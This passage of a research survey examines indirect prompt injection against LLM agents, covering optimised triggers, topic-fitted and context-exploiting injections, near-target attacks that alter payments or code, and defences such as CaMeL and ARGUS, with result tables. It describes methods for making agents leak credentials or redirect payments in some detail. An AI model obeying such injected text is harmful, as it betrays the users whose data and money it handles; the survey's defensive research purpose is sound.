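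Johnson and colleagues attacked a web-browsing agent that runs on Llama-3.1-8B. For each of five real websites, they searched for a trigger that would cause one fixed action, such as clicking a banner, whatever the user had asked for. They used 25 user goals in each search and tested the trigger on 200. The triggers succeeded at least 83% of the time on every site. Most of them had no slot for a new request, so an attacker who wanted a different action would have to search again. Some failures came when the user's instruction had only one obvious response, such as clicking a named logo.

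The team also looked for a trigger that would work across websites and make the agent send the user's login details to an outsider. They searched for it on eight login pages and tested it on 11 others. The agent leaked both the username and password on three of the 11, and at least one of them on six. Triggers seem to generalize less well across pages than across user goals, although copying login details is also a more demanding task than clicking a banner.

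The five website triggers failed when Johnson and colleagues tried them on two other models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. An attacker using their method therefore has to know which model the victim uses and have its weights, which rules out a direct search on most commercial systems. Phantom and later attackers that use reinforcement learning to write suffixes avoid this requirement by learning from the target's responses.

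### Merging local triggers

In *SEAL*, Zhou and colleagues propose an attack that merges triggers fitted to single contexts. It addresses the problem that made the handwritten patterns fail at later steps. An agent's context grows with every step, and the attacker can't know when the agent will meet the trigger. In one version, the malicious tool is described as repairing corrupted text, and the trigger is text that looks corrupted, placed in something the agent reads. With an ordinary string instead of an optimised trigger, this version worked in only 4 of the 52 test cases on Qwen-2.5-7B.

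Zhou and colleagues suspected that the agent was not mentioning the corrupted text in its reasoning. To check, they inserted a few words about the text at the start of the reasoning at each step of a 20-step task. The attack's success rate on Qwen rose from zero to around 90% at nearly every step, while neutral phrases in the same style did not consistently raise it. They therefore made those opening words the target output instead of the choice of tool.

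The search has two stages. GPT-5 first writes five tasks similar to the one under attack, and each step of these tasks supplies a context. The program then uses gradient search to find a separate trigger for each context, with a small penalty for strings that look unnatural. These local triggers correspond to A and B in the example above.

In the second stage, the program takes the local trigger that does best across all contexts and tries to improve it one token at a time. For each position, it averages the numerical representations of the local triggers' tokens and considers only the two vocabulary tokens closest to that average as replacements. It starts with the positions where the contexts agree most about the direction of improvement. It keeps a replacement only if the average score across all contexts goes up, and it stops when a full pass brings no gain.

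The merged trigger succeeded in 39 of the 52 cases on Qwen, or 75%. The local triggers alone had failed completely in several scenarios. A second version of the attack, which hides the trigger in the description of a tool for resolving contradictions, reached 79%. The benefit was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, where the unoptimised trick already worked 73% of the time and the two versions reached 90% and 77%.

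Merging doesn't have to lower the success rate much. Zhou and colleagues gave a rival method, UDora, the unrealistic advantage of searching for a new trigger at every step. It succeeded at five of six steps in one scenario and eight of nine in another. The single merged trigger for the corrupted-text version succeeded at six of six and eight of nine. The two methods search for different outputs, so this is only a rough comparison, but using one trigger across contexts seems to reduce success little when the contexts belong to the same kind of task.

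Triggers fail more often as the context differs more from the one they were built for. A corrupted-text trigger that succeeded every time in its original scenario worked only 50% to 83% of the time on three other tasks of the same kind. A trigger made for an agent with three tools worked 67% of the time with five tools, 33% with eight, and never with 20. Including 20 tools in the search brought the rate back up to 67%. The attacker therefore needs a fair idea of what the agent does and which tools it has. A search took two to five hours on a single graphics processor.

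### Damage from reformatting

Many applications change a document before the model reads it. A common design, retrieval-augmented generation, cuts long documents into pieces and gives the model only those that best match the user's question. Most such programs cut at line breaks where they can. The combined attack in the water notice spans several lines, so the claim that the task is complete may end up in one piece and the request for the bank statement in another. If the user asks when the water will be off, the application may then select the piece about Thursday morning and omit the one containing the request.

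Pasquini and colleagues designed their triggers to survive this treatment. They banned line breaks and unusual characters, and during the search they placed each injection at a random point in a harmless passage. They also favoured triggers that barely changed how the retrieval software represented the passage's meaning. In a simulation that split text into 500-character pieces, about 80% of the injections reached the model intact. Handwritten templates survived less often, mainly because of their line breaks. Fewer injections of every kind survived when the pieces were smaller.

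The 80% figure measures only how often the injected text reaches the model. If the model then followed it 91% of the time, as in the earlier test, and the two rates were independent, the attack would succeed about 73% of the time.

The harmless passage also has to resemble the user's question, or the application won't select it. The trigger can stay the same in every document, but the attacker has to surround it with text on a subject the user is likely to ask about, as Aim Labs did with the workplace topics in its EchoLeak email.

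## Fitting the wording to the document and the user

A template usually changes the subject abruptly, which may be one reason templates fail. In the notice about the water shut-off, the text would jump from Thursday morning to a bank statement within a line or two. A language model tends to continue with whatever best fits what it has read, which is usually a summary after a request for one and a notice about water. A model trained to resist injections may also have learned to treat an unrelated command in a document as a sign of an attack.

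An early experiment gives this idea some support. Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, asked eight models to answer questions from web search results that contained an extra instruction. Most of the models resisted an unrelated instruction better than one that asked another question about the results. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, are old, and the two kinds of instruction differed in more than their subject.

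*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes five test scenarios in which the injection never worked. In all five, the injected request was remote from the user's task, such as secretly copying a thank-you email to an outsider. But these requests were also destructive or needed high privileges, and the experiment didn't test the effect of distance from the task on its own.

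An attacker whose goal has little to do with the document can keep that goal but word the request so that it seems to follow from what the model has already read. The added text can move gradually from the document's subject to the request, or cite something about the user as a reason for it.

### A bridge from the page to the request

The attacker in *TopicAttack* can't see the user's question, but a page that an application retrieves is usually related to it, so the attacker uses the page's subject instead. In one example, a user asks for the land area of Jacksonville, and the attacker wants the answer to include an advertisement for Starbucks.

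GPT-4o uses the page and the request to write five exchanges between an invented user and an assistant. The first exchange is about the size of Jacksonville. Later ones gradually move towards the request, and by the end the user asks whether the city has any Starbucks branches. In the water notice, the conversation might begin with the time of the shut-off and move through the building's records to the documents a resident has to supply.

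The attacker then assembles the injection, starting with a short fake reply that suggests the model has already dealt with the real question. The five exchanges come next, followed by the request, written as the invented user's latest message. The injection ends with the passage meant to counter a repeated question, a reminder to follow only this request and treat everything after it as data.

### Tests against the combined template

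The team tested the attack on 900 questions from the Inj-SQuAD dataset, each with a page containing the answer. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's content appeared in the model's response, even if the response also answered the question. The table compares the fitted injection with the combined attack, the template that joins several handwritten patterns.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B, template | Llama-3.1-8B, fitted | Llama-3-8B, template | Llama-3-8B, fitted |
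|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 96.4% | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| Question repeated after the page | 42.2% | 79.7% | 49.9% | 79.8% |
| Special character between the page's words | 88.3% | 92.7% | 78.6% | 83.3% |
| StruQ | 56.0% | 98.2% | 16.7% | 98.7% |
| SecAlign | 1.7% | 90.7% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Without a defence, the template already worked so often that fitting the wording could add little. Fitting made a much larger difference under StruQ and, on Llama-3.1-8B, under SecAlign. SecAlign stopped both attacks almost completely on Llama-3-8B, but on Qwen2-7B the fitted injection succeeded 92.0% of the time and the template 0.6%. The paper doesn't explain why SecAlign stopped the fitted injection on Llama-3-8B, and three models are too few to tell which result is the exception.

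The results were similar on larger models. Against an undefended GPT-4o, the two attacks succeeded almost equally often, at 100% and 96.0%. When the developer repeated the question after the page, the fitted injection succeeded 60.4% of the time and the template 9.0%. Against GPT-4.1 with the question repeated, the fitted injection's success rate fell from 61.9% to 34.4% when four genuine questions and answers about the page came first.

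The versions of StruQ and SecAlign in these tests were probably weaker than they could have been. The team trained both defences itself, and the only attack in its training examples was a bare command added to the end of a document. This may be why the template reached 56.0% under StruQ, when StruQ's designers had reported less than 2% for handwritten attacks. Even the usual training sets are narrow. According to *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), they consist mostly of conflicting instructions, attempts to override the operator and tricks with delimiters. A model could learn to resist all of these and still follow an attack written as a friendly conversation about Jacksonville.

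Broader training seems to help. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) describes InstruCoT, a defence that trains a model on varied synthetic injections and teaches it to reason about each instruction. With this defence, Llama-3-8B resisted 88.5% of *TopicAttack*'s injections, compared with 21.2% for the undefended model. It resisted every injection that used the combined template, so the fitted wording was still harder to stop.

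Some newer filters check whether each part of a document is relevant to the user's question, which gives attackers another reason to match the document's subject. *MINE* (2026) tested one such filter on Llama-3.1-70B against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked and planted two passages on the document's topic. Against this filter, the attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on ordinary documents and 23.2% on long ones. Two defences that only add instructions to the prompt let through 61.1% and 80.1% of the attacks on ordinary documents.

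### How much comes from the subject

The fitted injection differs from the template in several ways besides its subject. It uses different speaker markers, it is much longer, it contains an invented conversation and it ends with a reminder. The paper includes tests that separate some of these. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the same 900 questions:

| Injection | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
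| Fake reply, then the request | 46.2% | 1.9% |
| The same, with the new speaker markers | 61.3% | 3.6% |
| With the five fitted exchanges added | 97.4% | 59.9% |
| With the reminder added | 98.2% | 90.7% |

The reminder accounts for about 31 percentage points under SecAlign, and it added 26 points when the developer repeated the question. It contains nothing specific to the page, so an attacker could paste it into any template.

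The five exchanges account for a further 56 points under SecAlign, but they add both an invented conversation and a gradual change of subject that starts from the page's topic. The paper does not test an invented conversation about something else. An easy way to do so would be to give each page a conversation written for a different page. If the success rate stayed near 60%, matching the conversation to the page would have contributed almost nothing.

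Some evidence suggests that an invented conversation can work without fitting the page. In plain text, Chang and colleagues' context-agnostic conversations raised the success rate on AgentDojo from 17.5% to 60.9% for Qwen-3, but only from 1.0% to 1.8% for Llama-4. On InjecAgent, the conversations lowered Llama-4's rate from 50.1% to 16.6%. Because the effect varies so much between models, we can't subtract it from *TopicAttack*'s results, which come from different models and tasks.

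Its tests on agents are even harder to interpret. On 510 of InjecAgent's direct-harm cases, the fitted injection succeeded 78.6% of the time against GPT-4.1, compared with 55.5% for the template. But in these tests the auxiliary model writes a conversation in which the invented user gradually gives the assistant permission to carry out the request. A model might obey because the subject changes smoothly or because the user appears to have given permission.

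### Perplexity and attention

The team also looked for signs of a smoother transition inside the models by measuring the perplexity of the injected request, which is high when a model assigns the words a low probability in their context. The fitted injections had lower perplexity than the templates. A smoother transition should have this effect, but the last exchanges already mention words from the request, such as "Starbucks". Repeating a word makes it more predictable, so an invented conversation on any subject might lower the perplexity if it ended the same way.

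They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word when it produces the next one. They divided the average attention on the injected request by the average on the user's real question. Attacks with a higher ratio succeeded more often, and *TopicAttack* had the highest ratio both with no defence and with either StruQ or SecAlign.

A high ratio can also occur without fitted wording, though. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) found that as a computer search improved triggers unrelated to the document's topic, they also moved attention from the user's prompt to the injection. The ratio may be high whenever an injection is working. Some of the increase may also come from the reminder, which was designed to keep attention on the request.

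The amount of attention a passage receives also does not show how much it influences the output. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), a study of injections against automatic graders, found that defensive instructions that received more attention did not necessarily suppress the attack better. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) altered a model's internal states instead of its text, and found that positions with only 6 to 8% of the relevant attention carried most of the causal effect in a seven-billion-parameter model.

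To establish a cause, researchers have to change the attention and see whether the output changes. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this on Qwen3.5-27B by blocking and steering attention to injected text, and concluded that attention helps determine whether an attack succeeds. Their injections came from an automated search, so the result still doesn't show that matching the page's subject attracts the attention.

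### Fitting the wording to the user's request

An attacker who knows what the user asked for doesn't have to infer it from the page. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker the user's request, the agent's public role and a description of the tool the attack needs. The attacker writes one injection for each case and gets no feedback from it. To choose which kind of wording to try, the attacker uses notes compiled from earlier attacks with other tools or goals.

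They compared this attacker with the combined template on three models, each with two prompt-based defences. The fitted injections succeeded 64.9% of the time on average in one benchmark, against 41.8% for the template, and 64.2% against 35.6% in another. The second benchmark had only 60 test cases, and each figure comes from a single run.

The gap includes the value of both the notes and the user's request, and the choice of model to write the injections also matters. In one test that kept the notes the same, switching the writing model from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-5.4-mini lowered the success rate from 84.5% to 63.0% on the first benchmark but raised it from 81.7% to 88.3% on the second. Some of the gains that papers attribute to context may therefore depend on which model wrote the injections.

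### Using a fact from the conversation

Han and colleagues' attack, ContextLure, goes further by using the user's earlier conversation with the agent. The attacker already has an aim, such as a transfer to the attacker's account, and searches the conversation for something that could justify it. A program lists candidate facts about events, resources, preferences, people, task progress or the user's goals, and records where each one appears.

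The attacker picks one fact and writes a single message around it. For example, if a payment failed earlier in the conversation, the message can mention the failure and present the attacker's transfer as the way to complete the payment. The agent can confirm from the conversation that the payment failed, and may wrongly treat this as evidence that the user authorised a transfer to someone new.

There are three ways of presenting the fact: by making the action sound important, by making it sound urgent, or by claiming that something bad will happen without it. After the attack, the program records any reason the agent gave for refusing, but doesn't use it to try again on the same case.

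Han and colleagues compared ContextLure with the benchmarks' standard attacks, with ChatInject, and with three automated attackers (AgentVigil, IterInject and Muzzle) that revise their injections by trial and error. The AgentDojo figures are for Qwen3.5-27B.

| Attack | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDojo utility under attack | InjecAgent ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 20.3% | 73.7% | 40.8% |
| AgentVigil | 21.9% | 79.8% | 52.0% |
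| IterInject | 24.0% | 77.5% | 58.2% |
| Muzzle | 30.2% | 67.9% | 80.4% |
| ChatInject | 32.3% | 69.5% | 85.8% |
| ContextLure | 33.8% | 67.4% | 87.3% |

The paper's abstract gives ContextLure's success rate on AgentDojo as 67.4%, but in the results table that is the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack, and the success rate is 33.8%. Averaging the results from the four environments, weighted by AgentDojo's current number of cases in each, gives the same two figures, so the number in the abstract almost certainly came from the wrong column.

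The 13.5-point gain over the standard attack is also less certain than it looks, because the comparison seems to combine separate experiments. In each AgentDojo environment, the rates for the standard attack, AgentVigil and IterInject are identical to those Chen and colleagues had already published in *IterInject*, from 510 cases. Only the overall rates differ (*IterInject* reported 26.3% for the standard attack), because ContextLure's totals give more weight to the office environment, where every attack does poorly. Han and colleagues themselves warn that differences between their test campaigns limit such comparisons.

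ContextLure's lead over ChatInject is only 1.5 points on each benchmark, and ChatInject's attacker doesn't need to see the user's request or the conversation. An attacker who could use either would therefore gain very little by reading the conversation. If each attack was run separately on all 949 AgentDojo cases, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to four points. ContextLure was ahead in all four environments and on all four models compared, so its advantage on AgentDojo may be real. But on the InjecAgent cases involving direct harm, ChatInject was slightly ahead, at 81.7% to 81.0%.

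### What the fact adds

Another experiment separates the fact from the way the attacker presents it. "Rewriting" here means making the action sound important or urgent, which an attacker can do without knowing anything about the user. These are success rates on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Standard | Fact only | Rewriting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 29.5% | 38.0% | 44.6% |
| Injection detector | 1.9% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 6.2% |
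| Lakera Guard, a commercial detector | 3.1% | 8.0% | 18.9% | 16.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 5.8% | 13.9% | 12.8% | 19.4% |
| Delimiters | 5.2% | 11.6% | 22.1% | 27.6% |
| User's request repeated | 2.3% | 13.3% | 23.6% | 21.6% |

Without a defence, rewriting alone added 13.4 points to the standard attack, and the fact alone added 4.9. Adding the fact to a rewritten request added another 6.6 points, about a third of the total improvement. With defences, the fact made the rewritten attack stronger in three cases and weaker in two. Han and colleagues give no case counts or margins of error for this table, so the smaller differences may be noise.

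Choosing the fact carefully didn't clearly help either. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attacks succeeded 43.5% of the time with a randomly chosen fact, 44.2% with a fact about the user, and 45.3% with a fact about the task, averaged over the three kinds of rewriting. On Qwen3.6-35B, task facts combined with urgent wording reached 84.0%, while the other eight combinations ranged from 27.6% to 50.4%. The high figure may reflect a real weakness in that model, but it is also the best of many combinations and didn't recur on DeepSeek.

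The wording mattered more, though its effect depended on the benchmark. In a matched test on 74 AgentDojo cases, Han and colleagues compared three kinds of rewriting, each with a fact included, to a plain request without one. Urgent wording raised the success rate by 14.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 28.4), while the other two kinds made almost no difference. On 198 InjecAgent cases, each of the three raised the success rate by 40 to 47 points.

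### Access to the conversation

The attacker has to read the conversation and then place a message where the agent will see it while the conversation is still in its context. Reading the conversation doesn't let the attacker send money or change a booking, so an injection is most useful to an attacker who wants the agent to act. ContextLure's result in AgentDojo's banking environment (74.7%, compared with 70.9% for ChatInject) is therefore more relevant to this attacker than its result on data theft.

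The test conversations also favored the attacker. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote them from collections of customer-service and booking dialogues, choosing cases where the user's task was unfinished, and each had five messages. An unfinished task gives the attacker an excuse to request another action, and a short conversation contains little to distract the agent from that request. Real conversations are longer and often end with the problem solved.

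Some attackers could learn a useful fact without breaking into any system. A dishonest airline employee, for example, could see that a customer's booking failed and mention it in an email that the customer's assistant will read. Other attackers would have to guess, and a wrong guess could make the attack less likely to succeed, as wrong names did for AgentDojo's template. Han and colleagues tested only facts that were actually in the conversation.

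## Fitting the attacker's goal to the user's task

An attacker can ask for something close to what the user already wants, instead of finding better words for an unrelated request. An assistant that refuses to forward a bank statement might still give the wrong day when it summarises the water notice. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this near-target prompt injection. They built a benchmark, NTBench, to test it.

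In their example, a user wants a public announcement for a workshop. The planning notes list a 10 a.m. start, a room and the organiser's private phone number, which the user wants left out. An attacker who can add a line to the notes could tell the assistant to drop the announcement and print one unrelated word. Or the attacker could ask for the same announcement with an 11 a.m. start, or for an accurate one that includes the phone number. A model that has learned to reject instructions to abandon the task might follow either of the last two instructions, because the result is still an announcement.

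### What counts as near

Let *y*ᵣ be a legitimate answer to a task, *d*(*y*, *y*ᵣ) a measure of how much another outcome *y* differs from it in content and structure, and *D* the set of outcomes that are incorrect or harmful for that task. The near-targets within a distance ε are

*T*(ε) = { *y* in *D* : *d*(*y*, *y*ᵣ) ≤ ε }.

A paraphrase of the correct announcement doesn't count because it is close to *y*ᵣ but isn't in *D*. The unrelated word is in *D* but too far from *y*ᵣ. The distance measures resemblance, not damage. For example, one wrong digit may be harmless in a page count but expensive in an account number.

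NTBench does not set a value for ε. Gong and colleagues asked a language model to keep as much of the legitimate answer as possible, then checked the result indirectly by measuring how much less probable each target was than the legitimate answer under a model. The median gap was 53 to 74% smaller for incorrect targets than for unrelated ones, and 45 to 61% smaller for harmful targets.

### NTBench's design and results

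For each task, the generating model received the user's request, the document and a legitimate answer. It then wrote some instructions that would make the answer incorrect and others that would make it harmful. In one AgentDojo task, for example, the user wants to set up a recurring payment of 50 to a known account. The incorrect version schedules the payment a day late, and the harmful version raises the amount to 51. For comparison, the unrelated goal is to change the user's password. Three experts checked 600 of the targets and confirmed by majority vote that 87 to 98% of them were incorrect or harmful, depending on the category.

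The team tested seven models on ten language datasets, which cover question answering, extraction, summarisation and code completion. They also used two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, whose tasks include shopping and managing code on GitHub. Each sample got three attempts with each kind of goal, and the attack succeeded if any of the three worked. The unrelated goals came from the existing benchmarks. No injection had a wrapper, every model faced the same injections, and an error that the model also made without an attack didn't count. These are the success rates on the language tasks:

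| Model | Unrelated goal | Incorrect near-target | Harmful near-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |

Incorrect targets raised the success rate by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points, and harmful targets raised it by 1.7 to 17.3 points. On every model, one attempt at an incorrect target succeeded more often than three attempts at unrelated goals. The smallest increase, 1.7 points for harmful targets on Claude Opus 5, is weak evidence because the model that judged success disagreed with the human majority on 7 to 9% of the cases both labelled.

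Meta-SecAlign-70B is the most worrying case because its developers trained it specifically to resist prompt injection. That training may explain its low rate of following unrelated goals, but the model followed incorrect near-targets about as often as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. A benchmark with only unrelated goals would have made it look much safer than it was.

The agent results show the same pattern. On AgentDojo, the models followed unrelated goals in 1.5 to 5.9% of cases, incorrect targets in 7.5 to 32.4% and harmful targets in 2.8 to 12.8%. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, though, because a near-target attack usually needed only a tool call with the right arguments, while an unrelated one had to pass the benchmark's original check on the environment.

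### Separating the goal from the wording

Near-target injections differ from the unrelated ones in their wording as well as their goals. An instruction to change the workshop's start time has to mention the start time, so it fits the notes automatically. Separating the two effects would take four kinds of injection:

| | Generic wording | Wording fitted to the document |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated goal | NTBench's comparison attacks | *TopicAttack* |
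| Near-target goal | A stock instruction to give every date a day late | NTBench's near-target attacks |

NTBench covers only two opposite corners of this table, and *TopicAttack*'s results come from other models and tasks. To isolate the effect of the goal, researchers would have to compare the two kinds of injection in the right-hand column on the same tasks.

The appendix to Gong and colleagues' paper contains a prompt for doing this. It makes a language model rewrite an injection to match the document's subject, style and format, while keeping the attack's goal and any account numbers the same. But the paper reports no results for these rewrites, so nobody yet knows how many of the 9.3 to 35.8 points come from the goal. Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparisons don't show any benefit to an attacker whose objective is already fixed.

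Hou and colleagues keep the attacker's action fixed in a few matched examples. In one, the template combines a claim that the task is finished with an order to use a particular tool. The user had asked the agent to record the routing status, and the fitted version presents the same command as routing information for a review. They chose these examples to illustrate how an unwanted action can look like part of the user's task, and they don't estimate how often that happens.

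NTBench's generator also had more information than most attackers would. In the agent tests, its input included the legitimate next tool call, taken from the benchmark's answer key. This is realistic for some attacks, such as an invoice written by a vendor who knows the correct total, but less so for a web page posted by an attacker who doesn't know what its readers will ask.

### What a near-target is worth

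The higher success rates matter less because many near-targets are useless to attackers. Delaying someone's payment by a day earns an attacker nothing, and neither does raising it from 50 to 51 if the money still goes to the rightful recipient, although NTBench counts the extra 1 as harm. An attacker who wants a bank statement gains nothing by getting a model to misreport the day of a water shut-off.

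But some small changes are valuable to an attacker, such as changing the account number in a payment. In a code-completion task from NTBench, the harmful target turns off a setting that makes a program verify who it is connecting to. The result looks like ordinary code and could expose everyone who runs it. Harmful near-targets succeeded on 49.5% of the code-completion samples with GPT-5.6 Sol, which never followed the unrelated goals on that dataset.

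A near-target goal can also be reusable. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, product providers leave the agent to supply the personal details. Wang and colleagues tested which parts of the providers' instructions mattered, using GPT-5 as both the agent and the simulated user. In one environment, telling the agent to promote the product raised the share of users who chose it from 11.8% to 43.8%. Also telling it to connect the product to the user's needs raised the share to 79.9%.

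The attack failed when the product was unsuitable. In a replay of 43 proposals, the simulated users accepted 90.7% of those that matched a product to their real requirements and none of those that got the requirements wrong, however long the explanation was. The attacker's goal therefore has to be close to what the user needs as well as what the user asked for.

### Semantic distance

If resemblance to the user's task helps an attack, attacks should succeed less often as the requested action gets further from that task. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* proposes this explanation after a small experiment of 460 trials on 20 scenarios. Its argument about distance rests mainly on 100 attacks against GPT-4o-mini, 18 of which succeeded. Claude Haiku never carried out an injected request, partly because it often finished without reading the injection, so its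 results can't show any effect of distance.

The most vulnerable scenarios mostly involved files. In one, the user asks for a summary of a financial report, and the injection tells the agent to send the report to a supposed regulator. Forwarding the report is fairly close to reading and summarising it. One of the attacks that never worked was secretly copying a thank-you email to an outsider, which is much further from the user's task.

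Part of this pattern has a simpler explanation. The file tasks required the agent to use at least two tools, so it reliably reached an injection in the second tool's output. In many other scenarios, the agent finished before reaching the injection.

The study's results on wording are also evidence that distance is not a complete explanation. Two of the four data-deletion scenarios were among the five that never succeeded in the main experiment. When the injection used a helpful tone, or assigned the agent a new role, three of the four succeeded. A change of wording alone must therefore have made at least one supposedly out-of-reach goal achievable.

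*Context manipulation attacks* (2025) measured distance more directly, using numerical representations of meaning to compare each injection with both the user's task and the attacker's goal. The experiment altered a web agent's stored plans, which gives an attacker more power than adding text to a web page. The best injections for privacy attacks succeeded 53.3% of the time and were fairly similar to both the task and the goal. Similarity to both may be a more useful measure than distance from the task alone, because an injection identical to the user's request would achieve nothing for the attacker.

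### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Near-target attacks are especially hard to stop when the user leaves some of the decision to a document. For example, a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill expects it to take the amount and the account from the bill. The agent can't ignore the document, and the attacker can target the details it needs. A user who asks the agent to send $500 to a specified account has already decided both.

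In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues introduced AgentPI, a benchmark for these tasks. They judged that 34 of the 41 published defences they surveyed couldn't support such tasks. They then tested eight defences on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, using five kinds of task, each with a matching attack. The table shows the results for two of the stronger defences, Progent and MELON. Progent checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's task hidden and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs, since these probably came from an injection.

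| What the task involves | What the attacker does | Success against Progent and MELON |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool the user named | Switches the agent to another tool | Near zero |
| Copying a value from a document | Replaces the value, such as an account number | Still high |
| Checking whether a condition holds | Supplies a false fact | Still high |
| Comparing or calculating | Distorts the reasoning | Still high |
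| Following instructions in a document | Adds a malicious instruction | Near zero |

The two attacks that the defences stopped involve an unauthorised tool or a command that goes beyond what the user delegated. In the other three, the agent performs the kind of action it was supposed to, but with the wrong value or for the wrong reason. For example, a check on whether the agent may make payments can't detect a payment to the wrong person.

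AgentPI is limited evidence because it used one fairly old, small model. Weng and colleagues also point out that the benchmark was small and never released, so other researchers can't repeat the tests.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Defences that limit actions are still attractive because they don't depend on recognising the injection. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program, for example to fetch the latest electricity bill, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model, which has no tools, reads the bill and fills in those two values. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can apply a security policy before each action.

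Suppose the bill contains a request to email the user's bank statement to a stranger. The program has no step for sending email, and the model that reads the bill can't add one, so the attack fails however well the attacker words it. The program fixes which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions, before any model reads the untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this property control flow integrity.

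The values can still be wrong. If the second model extracts the attacker's account number from the bill, the program will pay the attacker. A policy that allowed payments only to saved recipients would prevent this, but it would also stop the user from paying a new supplier. A wrong day in a summary is harder to prevent with a policy, because a summary is supposed to contain information from the notice.

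An attacker can also exploit a program that contains conditions. Suppose the user's request calls for a program that pays a bill automatically if it is due this week and asks the user otherwise. A false due date makes the agent take the wrong branch. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this branch steering and notes that it is hard to prevent in agents that operate a computer's screen, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents and still lets untrusted data determine which branch runs. It also inherits a flaw in CaMeL's tracking that can leave a value marked as trusted even when the value depends on an untrusted condition.

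AgentDojo's tool filter has a similar gap, because it can't block a tool that the user's task needs. When Weng and colleagues tried it on the electricity bill with the hidden request for a second payment, it let the second payment through. CaMeL should do better on this version because its program would contain only one payment, but it could still send that payment to the wrong account.

Some goals need no tools. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) ran up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks, revising the injections along the way. Goals that only changed the agent's answer succeeded 40.6% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 81.4% against GPT-5.5. Goals that required the agent to change something in an application succeeded 7.9% and 28.5% of the time. The gap was much smaller for several weaker models, which followed both kinds most of the time. Limiting the agent's tools doesn't block an answer-only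 goal, whether or not it is a near-target.

Changing an answer can also have effects outside the conversation. In their classification of injections, Chang and colleagues describe an attack in which a user asks a command-line assistant about one customer in a spreadsheet. Text in a cell makes the assistant collect data from other rows and include it in its answer as a special control code. The user's terminal interprets the code and sends the data over the internet. Limiting the assistant's tools would not prevent this, because the assistant never calls a tool to send the data.

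### The defenders' reply and the cost in usefulness

Defenders can reply that no single measure has to stop every attack. Limits on actions block many of the goals attackers most want, such as deleting files or stealing unrelated documents, however the injection is worded. An attacker who can only alter details of the user's task may have much less to gain. This argument is good for an assistant that only summarises messages, but weaker for an agent that makes payments or writes code, where changing a single detail can do serious harm.

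Stopping the remaining attacks requires checking the evidence behind an action. Weng and colleagues' ARGUS does this by recording what the agent has read and how each item influenced its decisions. A language model marks each passage as legitimate or suspicious. Before the agent changes anything, ARGUS traces the details of the proposed action, such as the amount and the recipient, back to the passages that support them. It allows the action only if legitimate passages alone would justify it and the action stays within the user's original request. If ARGUS blocks an action, it tells the agent what to verify before trying again.

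The ARGUS paper compares ARGUS with other defences on its own benchmark of 320 attacks, using GPT-4o-mini. ACE and DRIFT check the agent's actions against a plan made from the user's request.

| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% |
| Tool filter | 8.8% | 65.0% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% |
| ACE | 11.6% | 80.0% |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% |

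The tool filter and MELON lowered the attack's success rate but also reduced the agent's usefulness by more than a quarter. ARGUS reduced it far less, from 92.5% to 87.5%, though the benchmark has only 40 distinct tasks, so that difference is two tasks. ARGUS prevented most of the harm but didn't help the agent complete users' tasks under attack. The agent completed 34.1% of them with ARGUS and 38.4% with no defence.

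AgentPI reports greater drawbacks from defences. With Progent, the agent completed less than 30% of its tasks even without an attack. It also ran about a fifth faster than an undefended agent, because it often refused early. With Task Shield, which uses a language model to check the agent's actions against the user's goals, the agent took about three times as long as it did with no defence.

Much of this drawback comes from fixing the limits too early. If a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice requested in her email, no program written before the agent reads the email can contain the right steps. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) gives the example of an email from Bob that links to a shared document with the real details of a booking. A defence whose limits didn't allow for the link can't grant access to the document later. It may also be too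 loose if it doesn't check that the email came from the right Bob.

ARGUS avoids this problem by waiting until the agent has read the document, but it then depends on a model to judge which passages are legitimate. When Weng and colleagues removed that step, the attack success rate rose from 3.8% to 25.0%, nearly as high as with no defence. They also gave human attackers full details of ARGUS and let them rewrite each injection once. The rate rose to only 5.9% overall, but it reached 15.0% for injections in messages between agents. Attackers who could revise more than once would probably do better.

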